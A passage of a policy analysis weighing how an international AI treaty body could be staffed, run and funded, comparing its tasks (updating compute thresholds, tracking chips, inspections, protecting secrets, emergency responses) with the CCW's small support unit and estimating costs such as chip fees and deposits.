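| Decision rule | Consensus | Consensus, plus a veto over the technical body | Consensus, then two-thirds |
| Permanent staff | Two professionals, with one more post agreed | Technical body with seven divisions | Secretariat |
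| Money | Assessed contributions from parties | Assessed contributions from Council members only | Dues, gifts and income from projects |
| Regular meeting of all members | Every year | Every three years | Every year |

WAICO's voting rule is more permissive than the CCW's, but its tasks are also less contentious. They include matching suppliers of AI with countries that need it, training people and aligning technical standards, all for civilian purposes. Magliveras lists no inspections among these tasks. Governments might accept a majority vote on training courses but not on who may enter their data centres.

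OpenAI has backed a formal US-led body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a "simple framework" built around a US-led forum. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, replied that this was "not nothing" but that the world needed an international AI agency. They did not want a few companies or powerful states to decide the technology's future.

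Proposals differ on who should lead such an agency. *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (Bayer, 2026) calls for the European Union to lead it. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a treaty signed by all UN members and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes to build the agency in phases, starting from the institutes that several governments have already set up to test AI models. In the fifth phase, inspectors would visit only the largest groups of chips, where they might check a few racks at random for tampering with the remote monitoring. An agency that sets standards, shares benefits and carries out inspections could eventually follow.

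### What exists now

The existing AI bodies mostly resemble the CCW, in that they borrow their staff and meeting rooms from somebody else.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). Council of Europe staff are to serve the meetings of the convention's parties. Magliveras reports that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it by August 2026, almost two years after it was concluded, and none had ratified it. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it would not supply inspectors even if states ratified it.

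The UN has a scientific panel on AI and holds a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew on the panel's first report and included all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. UNECA's *Global Dialogue draft theme and structures* explains that the dialogue lasts two days and is held alongside other UN conferences. This arrangement is cheap even by the CCW's standards. Magliveras thinks these UN initiatives cannot produce binding rules.

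The best technical staff work for national governments. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited people from American developers for temporary government posts. According to tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, it was also the only government body outside the United States that could test Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, before wider release. Each government pays for its own institute, and their international network is not based on a treaty. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that these countries jointly develop the technical capacity for verification.

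In September 2026, the United States and China proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". After the summit, the United States announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A bilateral channel like this needs staff on duty at all hours in each capital, but it doesn't need a secretariat.

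Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The plan is still only a proposal, which the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The G20 has no permanent secretariat either, so the country holding the presidency does most of the work.

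### Six tasks and a two-person office

The draft by Scher and colleagues is specific enough to compare with the CCW's support unit task by task. The time limits in the table come from the draft. The list of skills and the last column are judgements based on the draft and the unit's record.

| Task | Skills needed | Time limit | Could a unit like the CCW's do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convening meetings | Diplomacy, interpretation, record-keeping | Review conference every three years | Yes |
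| Updating thresholds | Machine-learning engineering, model testing | At once if security requires it | It could circulate proposals |
| Monitoring chips and training runs | Chip design, networking, data analysis | First registers in 120 days, updates every 90 days | It could keep a register but not check it |
| Inspection | Trained inspectors on call | Access within 24 hours | No |
| Protecting secrets | Security clearance, cryptography | Permanent | No |
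| Emergency decisions | Duty officers with authority to act | Reply in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days | It could pass on messages |

There are hardly any published cost estimates for these tasks, except for meetings. The CCW's figure of about 35,000 dollars a day is a fair guide for open meetings. A council that discusses intelligence reports would also need secure rooms and interpreters with security clearance, which the UN's ordinary conference services don't provide.

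### Thresholds that go out of date

A CCW-style review every five years would be far too slow for training limits. According to its announcements, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, five months later. At that pace, the company would release twelve models between reviews.

The more serious problem is that developers need less computing power each year to reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP run would need:

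compute after t years = 10^24 ÷ 3^t

After three years, training a model as capable as one that the treaty had banned at the outset would take about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which the draft would still monitor. After about four years and two months, the compute needed would fall below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins, and a developer could train such a model without telling anyone. After five years, it would take about 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

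Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep unmonitored, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. After five years of average progress in training methods, the same chips would need three days to match the banned run. The draft also restricts research into better training methods to stop this progress, but it is uncertain how well that would work, and a single discovery can produce faster progress than the average.

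The draft lets the director-general change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. This partly reverses the usual effect of consensus, because the new limit stands for a month even if the two governments can't agree on it. Either of them could still end it sooner with a veto.

Choosing the new threshold is also difficult. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites work by Puri, who found that models far below the usual thresholds can be dangerous, but that simply lowering the thresholds would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects. The technical body would have to test models to find out which are dangerous. It would also keep a list of permitted training methods and decide who gets exemptions, for example for medical AI or self-driving cars.

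The CCW's support unit could send a proposed change to every party by the next morning. It can also prepare papers on technical subjects, as it did on definitions of autonomous weapons. It could not test a model, and hiring people who can would be expensive. Uppsala University (2026) puts the yearly pay of inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies at 80,000 to 130,000 dollars, and that of senior frontier AI engineers at 500,000 to 3 million dollars. One engineer at the bottom of that range would cost about four fifths as much as the CCW's two posts did in 2026.

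A treaty body might not have to match those salaries. Britain's institute has attracted people for a few years at a time, and some engineers would accept a pay cut for work they think important. But short stays mean that the office keeps losing experienced staff. Uppsala University reports that the chemical weapons agency already has this problem because its staff must leave after seven years.

### Finding the chips

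Most verification plans rely on counting computers because data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the UN's scientific advisers, explains that computing hardware is physical, measurable and possible to withhold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides the work into watching chips at declared sites, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding undeclared ones.

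They consider declared sites manageable, since inspectors can insist on cutting the power as a last resort. New chips are also fairly easy to track because so few companies make them or their key components. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines for printing the most advanced chips, three firms make the specialised memory, and TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all the advanced processors.

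Hidden chips would be the main weakness in verifying a frontier AI treaty. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. But its catalogue of large data centres gives locations for only 15 percent. Epoch compiled the catalogue from public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with intelligence services could find more.

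Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets its limit at 16 H100s, 625 times fewer. They acknowledge that finding sites with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult, and they chose 16 partly because a lower limit would make the search harder still.

Checking what known chips are doing is a separate problem. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing at the time, but could after about five years of serious effort. One approach requires new monitoring hardware in data centres, plus a data centre that both sides have checked and can trust with confidential calculations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly concludes that the hardware tools that would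 help a treaty most are still in development or speculative, and that the ones that are ready don't help much.

Some methods are available sooner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, three of which depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. Both sides should be able to run a joint system of guards and cameras at the gates of a data centre in less than two years, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The guards and cameras could show that nobody had carried chips away, but not what the chips were computing.

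The CCW's unit already maintains databases of national reports, and with some help it could keep a register of declared chips. If as many states failed to report their chips as fail to file CCW compliance reports, the register might still work, provided those states owned few chips. But someone would have to verify how many they owned, and nobody at the CCW has ever had to check a report.

### Inspectors, secrets and emergencies

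Under the draft, a party can request an inspection of a suspected site anywhere in another party's territory. If the Council agrees, the host must grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials can watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each party must accept up to twenty such inspections a year, slightly more than the eighteen under New START. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were still arguing over whether a nuclear test ban should allow three inspections a year or seven.

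The Council approves inspections by consensus, and its members are the two countries with the most advanced AI, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The inspected government must also approve the inspectors. For these two parties, the system therefore depends on continuous monitoring of declared sites and on their own intelligence services, though each would learn something from the other's refusal of an inspection.

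Routine checks would probably need more people than surprise ones. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve in writing every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and either could refuse. Scher and colleagues don't estimate how many runs that would be.

These inspectors would see valuable secrets. The draft forbids them to remove data or storage devices and requires a log of who looks at training data. The technical body must also protect commercial and state secrets, but it "does not filter or withhold information" from the United States and China. So a French or Korean company would have to accept that what it showed the inspectors could reach the governments of its strongest competitors.

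Harack and colleagues treat the conflict between transparency and security as a central political problem, which is why they want machines to do the confidential checking. In the nearer term, a treaty body would need secure computers, staff with security clearances that rival governments accept, and penalties for leaks. The CCW's unit, by contrast, puts documents on a public website, and most complaints about its secrecy come from campaigners who want more of its meetings on video.

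In an emergency, a government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days of the complaint. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for a similar reply. The technical body can also order a pause in a monitored training run if the model shows worrying abilities.

A two-person office can't keep someone on duty day and night. Extra staff alone would not make the response to an emergency fast enough, since the CCW's silence procedure can take a week even for an uncontested decision. Detecting an emergency may be harder than responding to it. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to detect and respond to computing emergencies as unverifiable today, and only "maybe" verifiable after five years of work.

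### The case for starting small

A treaty with few deciding governments could begin sooner. Any of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision, whereas a council of the United States and China would have only two potential vetoes. Scher and colleagues limit the number of deciding governments for this reason. Their plan also reaches the full treaty in stages, starting with a joint declaration and early research on verification. The next steps are secure communication channels, yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, followed by pilot inspections and limits on training.

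The early stages cost little and need almost no international staff. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust. The September proposal for an alert system addresses the need for warning signs, but an alert alone doesn't act as a brake.

Past arms control agreements also support letting governments do their own checking at first. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 verification arrangements in 31 agreements. In bilateral agreements, the parties checked each other in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements with more members, a body created by the treaty did the checking in only 26 percent of cases. *Who Watches?* recommends starting with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee AI labs, while preparing an international inspectorate for later.

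A treaty can also start small by banning only what its members can check. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. Scher and colleagues mention a similar option for AI, in which governments would declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100s within ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty days, and smaller ones later. Inspectors would have time to learn, but owners of small clusters could use the delay to hide them.

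The main political objection to a small institution is that it can leave states with unequal power. *Who watches the watchers?*, an analysis of 128 arms control agreements, found that monitoring powers and the burden of compliance tend to grow together, while the power to contest decisions lags behind. It predicts that poorer countries would carry the burden of an AI treaty without much authority, and that this would make the treaty unstable. The draft by Scher and colleagues has this imbalance. A state outside the Council would have to admit inspectors and, if it withdrew, give up or disable its larger groups of chips, but it would have no vote on changes to the rules.

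Those states might still join, because generally only members could buy AI chips. Whether they stayed would probably depend on how the two leading members behaved.

### If the inspectorate is late or short of money

A weak inspectorate can be worse than none if governments rely on it. A state that trusts the inspections may slow down its own AI projects while a rival continues in secret. Without an inspectorate, the state would know that it had to depend on its own intelligence agencies. The rival's advantage could also be hard to reverse, since a trained model is easy to copy.

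Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, makes a related point about warning time. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, so that other governments would have time to negotiate if it broke the rules. Having an agency was not enough on its own. Under a treaty that allows AI chips to keep running, the warning time could be much shorter, because a government that decided to cheat would already have the chips. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to keep existing AI services available.

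Delay is especially harmful at the beginning. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that if every new chip is tracked from the factory, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty starts. An inspectorate that started two years late would have to search for two more years' worth of untracked chips. At the threefold yearly rate, it would also have to look for clusters about a ninth of the size, because these would now pose the same danger.

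This argument is strongest against a treaty whose limits take effect before anyone can check compliance. It is weaker against a modest agreement on alerts and disclosures, which requires no state to give up an advantage. Governments with good intelligence services would be unlikely to stop using them just because a treaty body existed, and for this reason the draft requires the United States and China to keep independent verification programmes. The risk of being misled by an underfunded inspectorate falls on smaller states, which have no satellites of their own.

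As a safeguard, the draft also requires owners to switch off any group of chips whose activity the technical body can't verify, and factories to stop making chips that nobody can track. If the inspectorate had too few staff, expensive machines would sit idle, and their owners would have good reason to press governments to fund it. But someone has to confirm that the machines are off, so even this rule requires a minimum number of inspectors with secure funding.

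Verification research is therefore a poor place to save money. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from several countries including China, calls for research that both sides can trust and notes that the available methods vary in maturity. Harack and colleagues estimate that the work will take five years. If that is right, governments that wait for a treaty before starting it would still have limits they could not check when the draft's first review conference met after three years.

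### Who would pay

Suppose the technical body cost 100 million dollars a year, roughly the chemical weapons agency's budget. This figure is only an illustration, since an AI inspectorate with highly paid engineers and its own hardware could cost far more.

If only the United States and China paid, the treaty would avoid a long list of small debtors, but there would be no one to make up a large missing payment. Their rates on the UN scale are about 22 and 20 percent. Under the CCW's formula, the United States would therefore owe 52 percent, or 52 million dollars, and one late vote in Congress could leave the inspectorate without half its income.

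A fee on chips would spread the cost more widely. At 5 dollars a year for each of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate, it would raise 101 million dollars a year. Owners would barely notice, because the chips cost around 31,000 dollars each in 2025. If inspectors could charge only for the 15.7 million chips with a known owner, the income would fall to 78.5 million dollars a year. The fee could fall due when a chip leaves the factory or changes hands, since the technical body has to approve every transfer anyway and would withhold approval until the fee was paid.

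Company funding would make the inspectorate depend on the companies it inspects, a few of which own most of the chips. A fixed fee written into the treaty is safer than voluntary gifts, which a company can withdraw when it dislikes a finding. WAICO will accept corporate gifts if its council approves them and they don't distort its work. That may be adequate for training courses, but it would look bad for an inspectorate to accept such gifts.

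An endowment would give the most independence. If the fund could safely spend 4 percent of its value each year, it would need 2.5 billion dollars to produce 100 million. Governments would have to pay 25 years of costs at the start, which few finance ministries would accept for a treaty that might not last that long. A fixed income could also become too small if the inspectors needed new equipment.

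Paying in advance would achieve much of the same for less. The CCW's 90-day rule protects the UN from unpaid bills, but it stops the work when money is late. An inspectorate needs a balance large enough to keep it working while governments argue. If the United States and China split the costs equally and together deposited two years' worth before the treaty took effect, the account would hold $200 million. If one then stopped paying, the balance would fall by $50 million a year and last four years. A deposit of one year's costs would last two years.

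Penalties for non-payment would be the hardest part to negotiate. Taking away a debtor's veto in a council of two would leave the other member in sole charge, and neither government would sign that. The chemical weapons agency's two-year limit on debts would come too late for an organisation that might run out of money in months. Refusing to approve a debtor's new chip transfers would hurt sooner, since the technical body could start within the 14 days' notice that each transfer requires, but it might also provoke the debtor to leave. A deposit of two years' costs would let the other members delay the refusal while they negotiated.
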